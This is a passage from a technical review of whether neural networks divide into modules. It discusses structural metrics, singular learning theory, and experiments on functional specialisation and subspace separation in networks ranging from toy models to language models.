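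Many weak links can therefore outweigh a strong one, but only if their weights are above √ε, the square root of the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.0001, a hundred links of weight 0.02 count for a total of 30, while a single link of weight 1 counts for 2. If we raise the cutoff to 0.0025, √ε is 0.05, so the weak links count for nothing and the strong one counts for 1.3. Because the cutoff can reverse the order in the same network, the lack of a rule for choosing it is a serious problem.

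The metric defines "exchanges little" precisely without using mutual information. Two modules exchange little if fixing the activations that pass between them would remove few degrees of freedom. The shared-input circuit has no mediating activation, so the metric correctly gives zero exchange. In the XOR circuit, B is a mediating activation, so the metric counts its influence. The metric also avoids counting the joint states of whole modules, a count that makes mutual information between large modules so hard to measure. The loss cutoff sets the metric's precision, as bins or added noise do for mutual information.

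The metric counts mediating activations rather than connections, so a neuron that sends the same signal to ten neurons counts once. Adding up causal strengths neuron by neuron would count it ten times. Bushnaq and colleagues mention that w could be the sum of the weights from a mediating activation to the other module.

Counting weights still has problems. The two neurons whose weights of 3 and −3 cancel would count as two strong links. With raw weights, rescaling h1 would also change the strength of the cross connection, so link strength has to account for the size of the activations. And as with n-cut, putting the whole network into one module gives a perfect score, so the metric needs a further correction before anyone can use it to search for modules.

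### Why training might favour modules

Singular learning theory describes a learner that starts with a probability distribution over parameter settings and updates it with each example. After n examples, the probable settings are roughly those whose loss is within 1/n of the minimum. Their volume is proportional to n^(−λ), where λ is the learning coefficient, equal to half the effective parameter count. Suppose two kinds of solution fit the data equally well, one with an effective parameter count of 2 and the other with 3. Their learning coefficients differ by ½, so after 10,000 examples the first is more probable by a factor of about √10,000 = 100, ignoring constants. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins*, describe the theory as linking lower learning coefficients to both higher probability and lower expected error on new data.

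If separate modules give a network more degrees of freedom, learning should be more likely to produce modular solutions. That would be a reason to expect modules in networks that nobody designed to be modular, and it would link modularity to good performance on new data.

Conclusions about this ideal learner may not hold for real training. Researchers train networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a single setting of the parameters rather than computing a probability for every possible setting. Bushnaq and colleagues also acknowledge that the theory's predictions apply straightforwardly only at the global minimum of the loss. Training often stops before reaching even a local minimum.

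The benefit of modularity may also depend on how long a network trains. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares modular and non-modular parameterisations in a toy model with 1,000 tasks. The modular version gives each task its own parameter, while the non-modular version spreads the tasks across all the parameters. The modular version had higher loss early in training because it learned all the tasks at a similar pace, while the non-modular version concentrated on frequent ones. The modular version did better later, when the non-modular version was still performing poorly on rare tasks. The researchers built the modularity in, so this is not evidence that training would produce it, but it suggests that a network whose training stops early may gain little from being modular.

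### Where the argument is incomplete

Bushnaq and colleagues claim only that modularity goes with a lower effective parameter count when all else is equal. Their argument holds the linking parameters fixed, a gap they point out themselves. Letting those parameters vary can remove the advantage of separate modules. In the two-chain network, suppose the weight of the cross connection, t, can vary like any other weight. With the connection at 0.2, there are five parameters and three conditions: pq = 1, rs = 1 and tp = 0.2. With no connection, t starts at 0, and the conditions are pq = 1, rs = 1 and tp = 0. The effective parameter count is 3 in both cases.

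The effect disappears because doubling p no longer has to change y2. Halving both q and t makes up for it, which is the rescaling of h1 from before. This example favours the objection, since a neuron's outgoing weights can always undo a rescaling but could not undo every change. If y1 depended only on whether h1 was above 1, for instance, the first chain could distort h1's higher values in ways that no choice of t would correct for y2. Still, the rescaling example shows that the free directions omitted from the argument can cancel the whole effect, and nobody has worked out how often they do.

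There may also be no modular solution with low loss. Deleting the cross connection from the two-chain network changes what the network computes, so this is only an option if the task doesn't need that connection. Some tasks may require parts to exchange so much information that no low-loss solution is modular. Even if modular solutions exist, there may be far more non-modular ones, and the best of those could have both lower loss and a lower effective parameter count. Bushnaq and colleagues know of no compelling reason to expect this, but they do not rule it out.

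The argument also assumes that modules have separate outputs. Suppose two parts add u and v to a single output, with both starting at 0, so that the loss is (u + v)². The only free direction raises u and lowers v by the same amount, so it involves both parts even if they never exchange a signal. This is common in transformers, whose components all add to the same residual stream.

*Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Matveev, Esser and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar difficulty. The researchers trained small "student" networks to imitate a "teacher" network, and counted the directions in parameter space needed to recover a student's performance. Once the student was wider than the teacher, each extra neuron added 21 parameters but only 1.7 necessary directions, compared with 10.8 in narrower students. The extra neurons therefore added a lot of freedom, but pruning weights or neurons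 could not remove much of it. A single direction can mix the parameters of all the hidden neurons, which also makes it hard to assign to a module. The researchers were not looking for modules, though, and a network with clearly separate parts might behave differently.

Some evidence suggests that interactions between parameters reflect interactions between parts. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied how the language model Pythia-1B matches brackets. Changing the parameters of two components together can affect the model's predictions differently from the sum of the two separate effects. The size of this difference tracked the interaction between the components measured by ablating both. However, such a difference can also arise when two components merely add to the same output, so it does not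 show that they communicate.

Ji and colleagues also found that the learning coefficient is hard to estimate in a model of this size. The standard method samples parameter values near the trained ones, but with its usual settings it moved each weight by several times the weight's original size and changed the model's predictions. When they kept the samples close enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate no longer depended on the model. For now, this makes it difficult to check directly whether modular language models have fewer effective parameters.

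### The Local Interaction Basis

In a companion paper, *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tried to find modules in practice. They started from the idea that single neurons are the wrong units, and that a change of coordinates would reveal a simpler network with fewer interactions. Their method has four main steps.

1. In each layer, find the directions in which activations vary most across the data, and drop those in which they hardly vary. The standard technique for this is principal component analysis (PCA). Then rescale the remaining directions so that they all vary equally.
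2. Work backwards from the output. In each layer, use gradients to measure how strongly each direction affects the next layer, drop the directions with no effect, and rotate the rest so that each one should interact with few others. The resulting directions are the layer's features.
3. Measure how much each feature contributes to each feature in the next layer on every input, and average the results. These averages are the edges of a graph.
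4. Search the graph for modules.

For the last step, the researchers wanted groups of features that could be disconnected from the rest by removing only a few features. Finding these groups required too much computation, so they instead used the Leiden algorithm, a fast method for finding communities, to maximise a version of Newman's Q. Following the earlier argument, they used the logarithm of each edge, divided by the weakest edge needed to keep the network accurate. The experiment therefore tested a stand-in for the metric that combined the new theory with a score based on density.

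The first test used five small transformers trained to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Such networks usually solve the task with waves of a few frequencies, so one would expect a module for each frequency. In one network, the modules mostly separated the three main frequencies, 49, 38 and 36. But the researchers had picked this network because it was the simplest of the five, and had also adjusted a setting that controls module size. The modules were less clear in the other networks, and the researchers concluded that the search did not work reliably.

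The new coordinates worked somewhat better than the search did. The researchers compared them with PCA alone by removing as many edges as possible while keeping accuracy above 99.9%. The new coordinates needed fewer edges than PCA in all five networks across the attention layer, but in only three across the MLP layer. Across the five networks, only 3 of their features had no apparent effect on later layers, compared with 14 for PCA.

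The clearest success was with small image classifiers, MLPs with two hidden layers of 60 neurons. These reached only 47% to 48% accuracy on ten classes of photograph, but about 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to preserve that accuracy. The graph showed a path of strong edges from input to output, and the features along it distinguished animals from vehicles. The feature in the final layer did this nearly as well as the whole network, scoring 0.932 compared with 0.946 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. PCA spread the same distinction over several directions.

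When the researchers corrected this feature by setting it to its average value for the true category, the network's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This supports their account of what the feature does, but it does not show that the path is a module, because they did not measure how much information the path exchanges with the rest of the network.

On language models, the method brought little or no gain. In GPT-2 small, the first four features of a layer mostly tracked a word's position in the text, and PCA gave similar results. Other features were hard to interpret. With either method's coordinates, the researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the edges before the loss rose by 0.1, which they regarded as a fairly large increase. The new method did slightly better than PCA, though the results were noisy. Its advantage was more consistent in TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model trained on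 children's stories. The researchers found no evidence of modularity in either model.

This is weak evidence that language models lack modules. The search could not reliably find modules even in the addition networks, where there was good reason to expect them, so its failure on a larger and messier network is unsurprising. Wang's later map of GPT-2 small, based only on weights, showed a group of components with a recognisable function.

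Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that their coordinates were the problem. They had assumed that a layer has no more features than dimensions, but a language model may store many more by letting them overlap and using only a few at a time. No rotation of the layer could then separate them all. This overlap also limits the theory, because a parameter that matters only for a rare feature is free on most inputs but not all. Later work on parameter decomposition, such as *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), therefore looks for directions that are free on only some of the data.

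## Does separate wiring produce separate function?

If groups of neurons with separate wiring also did separate jobs, researchers could identify those groups from a network's weights, which takes far less work than intervening on its activations. In the most direct test so far, groups did separate jobs only when the wiring between them was extremely sparse. Two groups showed little or no specialisation even when 85% of their connections were internal. Other researchers have tested whether separate jobs lead to separate wiring, with mixed results.

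### Two subnetworks and one shared bit

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a recurrent network from two subnetworks of 100 neurons each. Within a subnetwork, every neuron connected to every other. Between the subnetworks, they included a fraction p of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction, and varied p from a single connection to all 10,000. Each subnetwork received its own handwritten digit for five time steps.

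The network had to name one of the two digits, with the choice depending on whether they had the same parity (both odd or both even). Each subnetwork scored every possible digit, and the answer was the digit with the highest score from either subnetwork. A subnetwork therefore had to recognise its own digit and receive the parity of the other, so that it gave a high score only when its own digit was the right answer. Sending the parity takes one bit in each direction, while sending the digit's identity would take log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits.

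The number of cross-connections stayed fixed during training, but their positions changed. Whenever a cross-connection's weight reached zero, the training algorithm replaced it with a new one at a random position, which helped the network make good use of the few it had.

Because the researchers chose the wiring, they could calculate Newman's Q exactly. For every internal connection there are p cross-connections, so the share of connections inside the subnetworks is 1/(1 + p). Random placement would put half of them there, which gives

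Q = 1/(1 + p) − ½ = ½ (1 − p)/(1 + p)

Q is 0 when the subnetworks are fully connected to each other, and approaches 0.5, the maximum for two equal modules, as the cross-connections disappear:

| Cross-connections in each direction | p | Q | Share of a subnetwork's connections that leave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1,765 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 15% |
| 1,111 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 1% |
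| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.01% |

This version of Q counts every connection equally, whatever its weight.

### Three measures of specialisation

If separate wiring produces separate function, each subnetwork should process its own digit and contain little information about the other. Béna and Goodman measured this in three ways.

The bottleneck measure tests which digit one can read from a subnetwork's output. The researchers put a layer of five neurons between the subnetwork and its scores and trained the network on the main task. They then froze everything except the weights after the bottleneck and retrained those to recognise one digit or the other. The test needs the bottleneck because a readout from all 100 neurons did very well even when the recurrent weights were random.

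For the mask measure, which resembles the method of Csordás and colleagues, the researchers searched for the 5% of the network's weights that best recognised each digit with all other weights set to zero. They then counted how many of these weights lay in each subnetwork.

The correlation measure needs no retraining. It is the average correlation between a subnetwork's activations on two inputs that share one digit. If a subnetwork responds only to its own digit, its activations should stay much the same when the other digit changes.

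Each measure M gives one value for a subnetwork's own digit and one for the other digit. The researchers combined them as

specialisation = (M_own − M_other) / (M_own + M_other)

A subnetwork equally involved with both digits scores 0, and one involved only with its own scores 1. (On the bottleneck measure the practical maximum is about 0.82, because guessing already gives 10% accuracy on the other digit.)

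All three measures of specialisation increased with Q, so separate wiring did encourage separate function. But the bottleneck and correlation measures began to rise only above Q = 0.49, when fewer than 1% of the possible cross-connections were present. The mask measure rose slowly from the start, but not substantially until about Q = 0.4. At Q = 0.35, which Béna and Goodman call a high degree of structural modularity, there was still little or no specialisation.

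Few ordinary networks would pass such a test. The pruned digit classifiers in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* had an average n-cut of 0.33 when split into two clusters, so about 17% of a typical cluster's connection weight went to the other cluster. For two equal modules, this corresponds to a Q of about 0.33. The comparison is rough, since those classifiers are feedforward networks and n-cut accounts for the size of the weights.

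The thresholds are probably so extreme because training did not penalise the subnetworks for sending more than one bit, and a hundred connections can easily carry the identity of a digit. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that their task needs very little exchange between subnetworks and that this could explain the result. They suggest varying the number of bits that a task requires to see whether the threshold moves.

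The experiment is also relevant to definitions based on communication. A subnetwork can get information about the other's digit only through the cross-connections, so a lack of specialisation on the bottleneck measure is evidence of communication. Even when 99% of the connections are internal, the remaining 1% can apparently carry more information than the task requires. None of the three measures gives the amount of information in bits.

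### Separable inputs, limited resources and change over time

The final version of the study, *Dynamics of Specialization in Neural Modules under Resource Constraints*, appeared in *Nature Communications* in January 2025. Béna and Goodman reduced the subnetworks to 25 neurons to leave them little spare capacity, and varied the inputs and the architecture as well as the wiring. They replaced the mask measure with an ablation measure. For this, they trained a readout on both subnetworks to recognise the digits, then removed one subnetwork and recorded which digit was recognised less accurately. They also replaced the bottleneck measure with a similar probe, a separate network trained to recognise a digit from one subnetwork alone, and corrected every measure for its chance level.

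The main result held, with specialisation weak even above Q = 0.4 and rising sharply only near the maximum. The three measures followed similar curves, although the probe and the correlations measure what a subnetwork responds to (an upstream property) and ablation measures its effects (a downstream one). Lange and colleagues had found that clusters based on these two kinds of property have little in common. But they used their measures to find the clusters, whereas here the researchers fixed the groups in advance and used the measures only to score them.

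The sparsest networks have a weakness as evidence, because their accuracy was only about 60%. Subnetworks that recognised both digits perfectly but exchanged nothing could reach 50% by guessing which digit to report. The most specialised networks had therefore hardly solved the part of the task that requires communication. (In the first version, with 100 neurons per subnetwork, the researchers checked that every network performed well.)

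Specialisation also depended on the inputs. The more often the two digits were equal, the less the subnetworks specialised, presumably because each digit then carried a lot of information about the other. The subnetworks specialised more when the images showed letters and each subnetwork received letters from a different set. Features in real environments tend to occur together, so a network there would often specialise less. Béna and Goodman give the example of horses, which are more likely than cars to have a green background.

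Limiting the network's resources encouraged specialisation, but which resource mattered most depended on the architecture. It was the number of cross-connections when each subnetwork saw only its own digit, and the size of the subnetworks when both saw both digits. Subnetworks that saw both digits specialised to some extent once each was too small to recognise both on its own. Their division of labour came mainly from this shortage of neurons, which neither Q nor n-cut would detect.

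The measures missed at least one kind of division of labour. When the subnetworks had separate outputs, one often made all the decisions and the other only supplied context. The deciding subnetwork had to recognise both digits, so it scored as unspecialised. Béna and Goodman point out that deciding and supplying context are arguably specialised functions too, but their measures detected only a preference for one digit.

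Finally, the researchers measured specialisation at every time step in networks with separate inputs and a shared output. With many cross-connections, specialisation dropped as soon as the subnetworks began to communicate and then stayed level, because the images did not change and the subnetworks had little new information to send. When the images contained fresh noise at every step, the subnetworks always had new information to send, and specialisation kept falling.

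In another test, the two digits appeared at random times. While only one digit was visible, both subnetworks specialised in it. Once both were visible, each subnetwork specialised in its own digit before the specialisation faded, and this happened faster with more cross-connections. The weights stayed the same throughout, so no score based on weights alone could detect these changes.

### Separating the weights of larger networks

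Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, tried a similar approach on image classifiers and language models. They assigned the inputs and outputs of a weight matrix W to k clusters and measured the share of squared weight that stays inside clusters:

C = Σ (Wᵢⱼ² where i and j are in the same cluster) / Σ Wᵢⱼ²

C is about 1/k for k equal-sized clusters drawn at random, and 1 if no connections cross between clusters. Because the weights are squared, one cross-connection of weight 1 lowers C as much as a hundred of weight 0.1, although the hundred add up to ten times as much weight.

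Networks trained in the ordinary way scored close to chance. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, spectral clustering with two clusters gave a C of 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. The small language model Pythia-70m scored 0.60 with two clusters and 0.24 with four, where chance would give 0.25.

The researchers then added C to the training objective, so that training favoured separate clusters. They drew the cluster boundaries arbitrarily, because starting from clusters found by an algorithm brought no lasting benefit. Two epochs of fine-tuning were enough to raise C in Pythia-70m from 0.24 to 0.97 with four clusters. A small transformer trained on modular addition reached complete separation in every component while still solving the task, and it seemed to use the same algorithm as an ordinary network.

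Separating the weights had much less effect on function. Golechha and colleagues turned off each cluster to test whether the network needed it, and turned off all the others to test whether that cluster was enough alone. In the CIFAR-10 classifier with separated weights, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. But the clusters of the ordinary classifier also specialised in particular classes, so an ablation result like this is weak evidence for the value of separate wiring without the same test on an ordinary network.

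The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-1B, a Google language model, on chemistry questions. Its clusters did not specialise in particular kinds of question, with or without separation, and the separated model performed worse.

The GPT-2 results are hard to use as evidence. According to the main text, one chart shows that only one or two clusters of the separated model could solve a typical example, but according to an appendix, the same chart shows that three clusters could each solve many of the examples alone. In another test, the separated model got about 80% of examples wrong when only one cluster was turned on.

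Separation did make circuits smaller. For each class of photograph, Golechha and colleagues removed the connections the classifier did not need, one at a time, and counted the parameters that remained. The ordinary classifier's circuits had 61% more parameters on average than the separated classifier's. Training for separation removes cross-connections directly, which could by itself explain the smaller circuits. Golechha and colleagues reply that only 1,024 of the 271,424 parameters were cross-connections. (A layer of 64 by 64 weights in four equal clusters would have 3,072, which is still only about 1% of the total.) Their reply holds if the circuits contained many more parameters than the number of cross-connections.

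Smaller circuits are useful to an analyst because they have fewer connections to examine, even if each cluster contributes to many functions. But the researchers measured C one matrix at a time, and clusters with a high C in one layer can still mix in the next. In the language models, for instance, they separated the matrices that lead into and out of the MLP blocks, but the clusters still write to the residual stream, and other components can combine their outputs. A C of 0.97 therefore does not show that the model consists of parts that exchange little information.

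### Do separable tasks produce separable weights?

If modules in the weights reflect different computations, training on a task with independent parts should produce more separate weights than training on a task without them. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* tested this prediction with images made of two pictures side by side, each squeezed to half its width. In the "same" datasets, both pictures belong to the same class and the network has to name it. In the "different" datasets, the classes are random and the network has to give the last digit of their sum. A network could handle the second task by using some neurons for the left picture and others for the right, then combining the two results at the end.

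These are the averages over five pruned MLPs for each dataset, with twelve clusters:

| Pictures | Halves | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Runs below all 50 copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | same | 8.92 | 9.04 | 3 of 5 | 99.5% |
| Digits | different | 8.46 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 | 94.0% |
| Clothing | same | 8.45 | 8.80 | 4 of 5 | 94.7% |
| Clothing | different | 8.64 | 9.05 | 5 of 5 | 72.4% |

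As predicted, the networks trained on different halves were more clusterable relative to their shuffled copies. For digits, the gap between real and shuffled networks was 0.72, compared with 0.11 for identical classes. For clothing, the gaps were almost the same, at 0.41 and 0.35. In absolute clusterability, the prediction held for digits but failed for clothing.

The separation was also slight, since in every case at least 70% of the weight attached to a typical cluster still connected it to the rest of the network. The two tasks differ in difficulty as well as in whether their parts are independent. Adding two classes is harder than naming one, as the accuracies show, and this difference alone might affect the wiring.

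The effect was even weaker in convolutional networks, which received the two pictures in separate colour channels. Of the 20 networks trained on different pictures, 4 were more clusterable than all of their shuffled copies, compared with none of the 20 trained on pictures of the same class.

The clearest result came from a task without images. A network received two numbers, x and y, and had to output 512 polynomials, each a sum of some of the nine terms from 1 to x²y². Since every term other than 1 appears in 256 of the polynomials, the researchers expected the network to compute the terms somewhat independently and then combine them. After pruning, the n-cut was 8.01, compared with 9.30 for the shuffled copies. It is less clear why computing the terms this way would give a low n-cut, because the neurons that compute a term would have to feed half of the outputs.

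These experiments examine only the wiring. To show that the clusters reflect the two halves, someone would have to ablate a cluster and check whether the network's performance drops on one picture but not the other.

### Separating the activity

In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) divided a recurrent network into two equal groups of neurons and, during training, penalised the mutual information between the groups' activations. A second network estimated the mutual information, and it was trained for 20 steps for each step of the main network so that its estimates stayed current.

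In one task, the network has to remember two independent bits. Brief pulses on four input channels switch each bit on or off, and the network has to keep both values until the next pulse. Because the bits are independent, the groups could in principle do the task without communicating.

The 20 networks trained with the penalty and the 20 trained without it all learned the task, but they solved it differently. The researchers compared how strongly each group's activations correlated with each output, on a scale from 0 (no difference between the groups) to 1 (each group correlates with only one output). The average was 0.07 without the penalty and 0.62 with it, though the results with the penalty varied a lot from run to run (standard deviation 0.32). Q, calculated from the correlations between neurons, was slightly below zero without the penalty and 0.30 with it. With the penalty, each group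 also developed stronger connections to the inputs and the output of one bit.

In the networks without the penalty, most neurons responded to both bits, even though the bits were completely independent. A separable task is not enough to produce separate functions, even in a small network, when a mixed solution works just as well.

Tomoda and colleagues report that the correlations separated earlier in training than the recurrent weights did, and they suggest that functional specialisation probably drives the change in structure. This order is less surprising because they penalised mutual information, which depends directly on the activations. Training therefore pushed the activations apart, and the weights only had to change enough to achieve this. Penalising the cross-connections instead might well reverse the order. The finding still shows that specialisation can develop before the recurrent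 weights look modular, and a search for dense clusters at that stage would probably miss it.

Noise may also cause separate wiring. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* uses a training penalty modelled on Poisson noise, whose variance grows with the average signal. A plausible explanation is that connections from active neurons carry noise, so a network does better without the connections its task does not need. This would favour separate wiring without anyone choosing the groups beforehand. It would also link wiring to function more closely than a penalty on connections between arbitrary groups, because the surviving connections would be the useful ones.

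### What one can infer from weights

The safest inference from weights is that groups with no path of connections between them exchange no information. Even one connection makes this less certain, because in Béna and Goodman's network it could in principle carry the identity of a digit, for example by using ten levels of activation. The sparsest networks specialised anyway, apparently because training did not produce such a code. The threshold of Q = 0.49 therefore depends on the task and the training method as well as the wiring, and there is no reason to expect the same number in other networks.

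The advantage of their toy task over a language model is that the subtasks and the necessary amount of exchange are known. Golechha and colleagues found no specialisation in Gemma, but the clusters may have divided the work in some way other than by type of chemistry question. They suggest that they may have looked at the wrong level of detail. But a toy task may be too easy to need specialised parts, and a large model trained on many tasks is under different pressures. Han and colleagues did find neurons specialised by domain in large language models, though they selected these neurons by their effects and did not show that they were separately wired.

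Another limitation is that Béna and Goodman, Golechha and colleagues, and Tomoda and colleagues all fixed the groups before training. Their experiments show whether groups separated in advance will specialise, but not whether the clusters in an ordinary trained network do separate jobs. Béna and Goodman also point out that they could have missed specialised functions spread across both subnetworks.

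Wang's map of GPT-2 small is the best counterexample, because it used only weights and no preset groups, yet identified a group of attention heads that copy repeated text. Weights can evidently help locate a function. But confirming what the group did required an ablation, and one success doesn't show how often a cluster of weights will have its own function.

The networks trained on two different pictures would be a good test case. A researcher could cluster the weights after training, ablate each cluster to see which picture it serves, and measure how many bits the clusters exchange. Repeating this with tasks that require more or less exchange would show how closely wiring, communication and function correspond when nobody has imposed the groups.

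## Are modules made of neurons, subspaces or parameters?

A search for modules can only find groups of the units it starts from. Most of the experiments so far started from neurons, but a network can carry out two entirely separate computations even when every neuron takes part in both.

### Two computations that share both neurons

Take the two-chain network without its cross connection, and suppose that its hidden neurons pass on their sums unchanged instead of applying a ReLU. Neuron h1 holds a, h2 holds b, and the outputs are y1 = a and y2 = b. We can plot the two activations as a point, with h1 on the horizontal axis and h2 on the vertical axis. Rotating every point by 45 degrees gives the new activations

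g1 = (a − b)/√2

g2 = (a + b)/√2

The next layer can undo the rotation, because (g1 + g2)/√2 = a and (g2 − g1)/√2 = b. The outputs are therefore unchanged, and input a still has no effect on y2. But each neuron now depends on both inputs and feeds both outputs.

Measures based on neurons do not detect the split. The n-cut of the two chains rises from 0 to 1, and Q falls from 0.5 to 0. Setting g1 to zero turns both outputs into (a + b)/2, so the ablation harms both computations equally.

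Subspaces, which are sets of directions in a layer's activation space, still separate the two computations. Removing the part of the activations along the line g1 = g2 sets y1 to zero and leaves y2 equal to b. Removing the part along the perpendicular line sets y2 to zero and leaves y1 unchanged.

The rotation leaves the outputs unchanged only because these neurons are linear. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so after a rotation it would set different values to zero. So we expect computations to line up with individual neurons more often when the activation function is far from linear.

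### Permutations, rotations and linear maps

Saha, Bergen and Khosla looked for hidden splits of this kind in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They multiply a layer's activations h by a matrix Q and divide the result into three blocks:

Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_res]

The first block should serve function A, and the second should serve function B. The third holds everything else, since any layer contains information about more than two functions.

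They use three families of matrix, each containing the one before. A permutation just reorders the neurons, so it succeeds only if the two functions use different neurons. An orthogonal matrix can also rotate the activation space, which is enough for the two-neuron example. The third family contains invertible matrices that can also stretch and skew the space, up to a limit.

Skewing matters when the two functions use directions that are not perpendicular. For example, if g1 = a + b and g2 = b, changing a moves the activations horizontally and changing b moves them along a 45-degree diagonal. No rotation can make these directions perpendicular, because rotations preserve angles, but the map z_A = g1 − g2, z_B = g2 separates them. The limit applies to the condition number, the ratio between the most and the least that a map stretches any direction. It is 1 for a rotation and about 2.6 for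 this map.

### How the researchers learn a map and test it

Saha and colleagues tested their method most thoroughly on recurrent networks with 256 neurons. They trained each map together with two linear readouts, one that had to produce the answers for task A from z_A alone and one that had to produce the answers for task B from z_B alone. This objective requires each subspace to be sufficient for its own task but does not prevent it from also serving the other task.

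They then ran the network on new trials, setting z_A or z_B to zero at every time step and converting the result back into ordinary activations. Their index of double dissociation is

index = max( min(Δ_A, Δ_B) − max(δ_A, δ_B), 0 )

where Δ_A is the fall in accuracy on task A when they ablate A's own subspace, and δ_A is the fall on task A when they ablate B's subspace. The index subtracts the worse collateral damage from the weaker intended damage.

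In one experiment, networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour at the same time, along with a signal indicating which to report. Ten networks averaged 87.2% accuracy on each. Ablating the motion subspace lowered accuracy to 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on colour. Ablating the colour subspace lowered it to 55.8% on colour and 84.6% on motion. The smaller intended drop is 31.4 points and the larger unintended drop is 3.6, so the index is about 0.28. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the index could hardly exceed 0.37 here.

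This split needed the third family of maps, because permutations and rotations scored close to zero for every subspace size the researchers tried, from 2 to 50 dimensions.

### Networks that looked non-modular

The main experiment used networks trained on 11 tasks from neuroscience. In the Anti task, the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In DM1, it receives two stimuli and must report the stronger one. These two tasks have no obvious computation in common.

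In 2019, Yang and colleagues compared how much each neuron's activity varied during each task. They found clusters of specialised neurons in networks with a softplus activation function (a smoothed ReLU), but not in networks with tanh (an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1). Saha and colleagues confirmed this, finding that 74% of neurons in the softplus networks specialised in Anti or DM1 by their criterion, compared with 30% in the tanh networks.

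They got these scores on the index:

| Activation function | Neurons ranked by variance | Learned permutation | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| softplus | 0.59 | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

A response counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the target, so random responses would be correct 20% of the time and the index could hardly exceed 0.8. The softplus networks score close to 0.8 with a rotation, and the tanh networks score a little over half that with a linear map. Since no permutation of the tanh neurons scored above 0.08, a researcher who ablated only groups of neurons would have concluded that the tanh networks were not modular.

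The shape of the activation functions may explain the difference. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so a tanh network can easily mix two computations across its neurons, much like the rotated network above. Softplus responds very differently to positive and negative summed inputs, which makes such mixing harder to undo.

### Images and language

For image and language models, Saha and colleagues trained the maps on pairs of examples that share one property and differ in another. To separate content from style, they redrew 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings. They trained the map to place versions of the same photograph close together in the content subspace, and different photographs in the same style close together in the style subspace.

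They then looked up each test image's 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace. In Swin-Base, an image transformer, the share of neighbours with the same style was 16.1 times as high in the style subspace as in the content subspace. The share with the same content was 5.3 times as high in the content subspace as in the style subspace. With rotations these ratios were 7.2 and 2.6, and with permutations they were about 1. Most other image models gave similar results, but in the ResNets the style subspace was hardly better than the content subspace at finding images of the same style.

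For language, the two properties were grammar and meaning. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the meaning subspace found a sentence's grammatical counterpart about 5% as often as the grammar subspace did, and the grammar subspace found a paraphrase 21% as often as the meaning subspace did. Permutations did not separate the two properties. The result for meaning is somewhat easier to achieve because paraphrases often share words with the original sentence.

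The paper shows only that each subspace can retrieve the right neighbours, although its abstract describes these functions as dissociating "under subspace ablation". The researchers did not remove the content subspace and check whether the model became worse at recognising objects but could still judge textures, though they propose this test as a next step. Retrieval measures an upstream property, and Lange and colleagues found that such properties can be a poor guide to downstream effects.

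In the networks for motion and colour, Saha and colleagues also found the single direction in activation space that best predicted the strength of the motion evidence. It accounted for 77% of the variance, but ablating it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The content subspace of an image model might also be easy to decode but have just as little effect on the output.

### Whether the map creates the split

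A network with 256 neurons has many possible rotations, and far more invertible maps, so one of them might produce a double dissociation by chance. The way the researchers chose their maps adds to this concern. Every 100 rounds of training, they estimated how much each ablation damaged its own task, and at the end they kept the version with the highest estimate.

In the paper's appendix, the researchers compared the learned map for each motion-and-colour network with 100 random maps that stretched the space exactly as much but in other directions. The random maps had an average index of 0.0009, compared with 0.26 for the learned maps. This is a weak test, since the learned maps were found by a search and the random ones were not. The researchers also trained maps on shuffled answers, and these averaged 0.01. That is a better test, although a readout has nothing to learn from shuffled answers,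 so the resulting subspaces might matter little to any task.

The most convincing control used tasks that overlap with DM1 because they require the same comparison. One adds a delay between the two stimuli, and another adds a second set of stimuli that the network must ignore. Even with real answers and the best of all the linear maps tried, the index never rose above 0.052 for either task paired with DM1. The method can therefore show that two functions have no separate parts, as any useful test for modules must be able to do.

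The limit on stretching is less reassuring, because some of the maps for image models had condition numbers of around 10,000. Such a map can greatly magnify a direction in which the original activations hardly differ, and this can change retrieval results, which depend on distances. The researchers report that content and style also separated at much lower condition numbers, which suggests that extreme stretching was not necessary.

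Like most functional tests, the method also needs somebody to name the functions first, and it has so far handled only two at a time. Most of the network can end up outside both subspaces. In the motion-and-colour networks, the index stopped improving once each subspace had 15 to 20 dimensions, which leaves over 200 of the 256 dimensions in the third block. Ablating that block lowered accuracy on both tasks to about 72%, so these networks seem to have two small specialised parts and a large shared one.

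### Separate subspaces can still exchange information

We can learn little from a split within one layer about whether the parts stay separate in the next. If we restore the cross connection of 0.2 in the two-chain network, h1 and h2 still hold a and b separately, but y2 becomes b + 0.2a, so information from the first chain reaches the output of the second.

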